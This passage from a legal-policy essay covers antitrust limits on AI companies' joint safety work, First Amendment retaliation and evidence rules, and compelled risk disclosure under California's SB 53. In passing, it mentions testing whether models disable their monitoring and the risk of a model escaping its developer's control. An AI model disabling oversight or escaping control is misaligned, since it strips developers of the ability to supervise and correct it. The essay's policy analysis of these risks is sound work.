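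Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter explaining whether it would challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that both agencies are updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options allow more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

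But guidance binds at most the agency that gives it. Even if the Justice Department had approved the companies' conversations, the four subscribers could have sued over them. A company that worries about private lawsuits therefore needs an act of Congress, or at least a judge who finds the government's approval persuasive.

Under an older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture owe only actual damages if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law. In the example, that would cut damages from $900 million to $300 million. Judges must also weigh the venture's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. The act would suit a shared program for testing whether models disable their monitoring, but it was not designed to protect a pact to delay releases.

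A full antitrust exemption looks politically unlikely. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown might also save the leading companies a great deal of money. Those companies would have less to gain from abusing a waiver that covered only the exchange of information about dangers.

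Even with a well-drafted waiver, if four developers discuss a fault at a protected meeting and one later releases a model that has it, victims could demand the minutes and use them to prove that the company knew. A waiver meant to encourage frank talks would therefore also need a rule limiting the use of those minutes as evidence.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish a company for what it says. To prove retaliation, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech and that officials acted against it because of that speech.

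In 2026, Anthropic tried to prove in court that the government had retaliated against it. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

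The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions involve different statutes, so both could survive. They show how uncertain this protection is when officials can offer a security reason for the punishment.

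A victim's lawyer who reads an executive's warning to a jury is trying to prove what the company knew. The damages are for the injury, not the warning. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a man had urged others to attack a white boy after they discussed a scene from the film *Mississippi Burning*. Wisconsin used his words to show that he had chosen the victim because of his race, which increased the maximum sentence. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this, holding that the First Amendment "does not prohibit the evidentiary use of speech" to prove motive or intent. It noted that courts use employers' remarks the same way in civil discrimination cases.

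The speech still has to be relevant. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Court threw out a death sentence because prosecutors had told the jury that the defendant belonged to a white racist prison gang, although his membership had no connection to his crime. An AI company might cite that case to keep out evidence of an executive's general views about humanity's future, but the case would not help it exclude a statement about the model that caused the harm.

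The AI companies have a somewhat better First Amendment argument in the antitrust suit, because the subscribers allege that the companies' public advocacy was itself the agreement. A judge might hesitate to infer a conspiracy merely because executives supported the same policy. But if other evidence proves that they made an illegal agreement, making it in public would not protect them.

### Challenges to compulsory disclosure

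The First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to speak. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Congress could make the dispute irrelevant by overriding the law. A June draft of federal legislation would have done so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

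The early ruling is encouraging for the parts of SB 53 that require facts, such as test results and incident dates, but the parts that require judgment are more vulnerable to challenge because courts are warier of compelled opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the danger. The judges considered these reports compelled speech even though the businesses would have given them to the state rather than the public.

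A developer challenging SB 53 could compare the summaries of catastrophic risk it requires with those reports. California would answer that it is regulating dangerous products, not opinions about which content is harmful, and that SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and describe their own methods. California has the better argument when the risk is that a model will escape its developer's control. The law is closer to *NetChoice* when the risk is that a model will tell someone how to make a weapon, because the state is then asking about the effects of information.

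If a court struck down the duty to summarize these risks, developers could still publish the same judgments voluntarily. But their lawyers could then advise against it, and plaintiffs could still use whatever the companies published.
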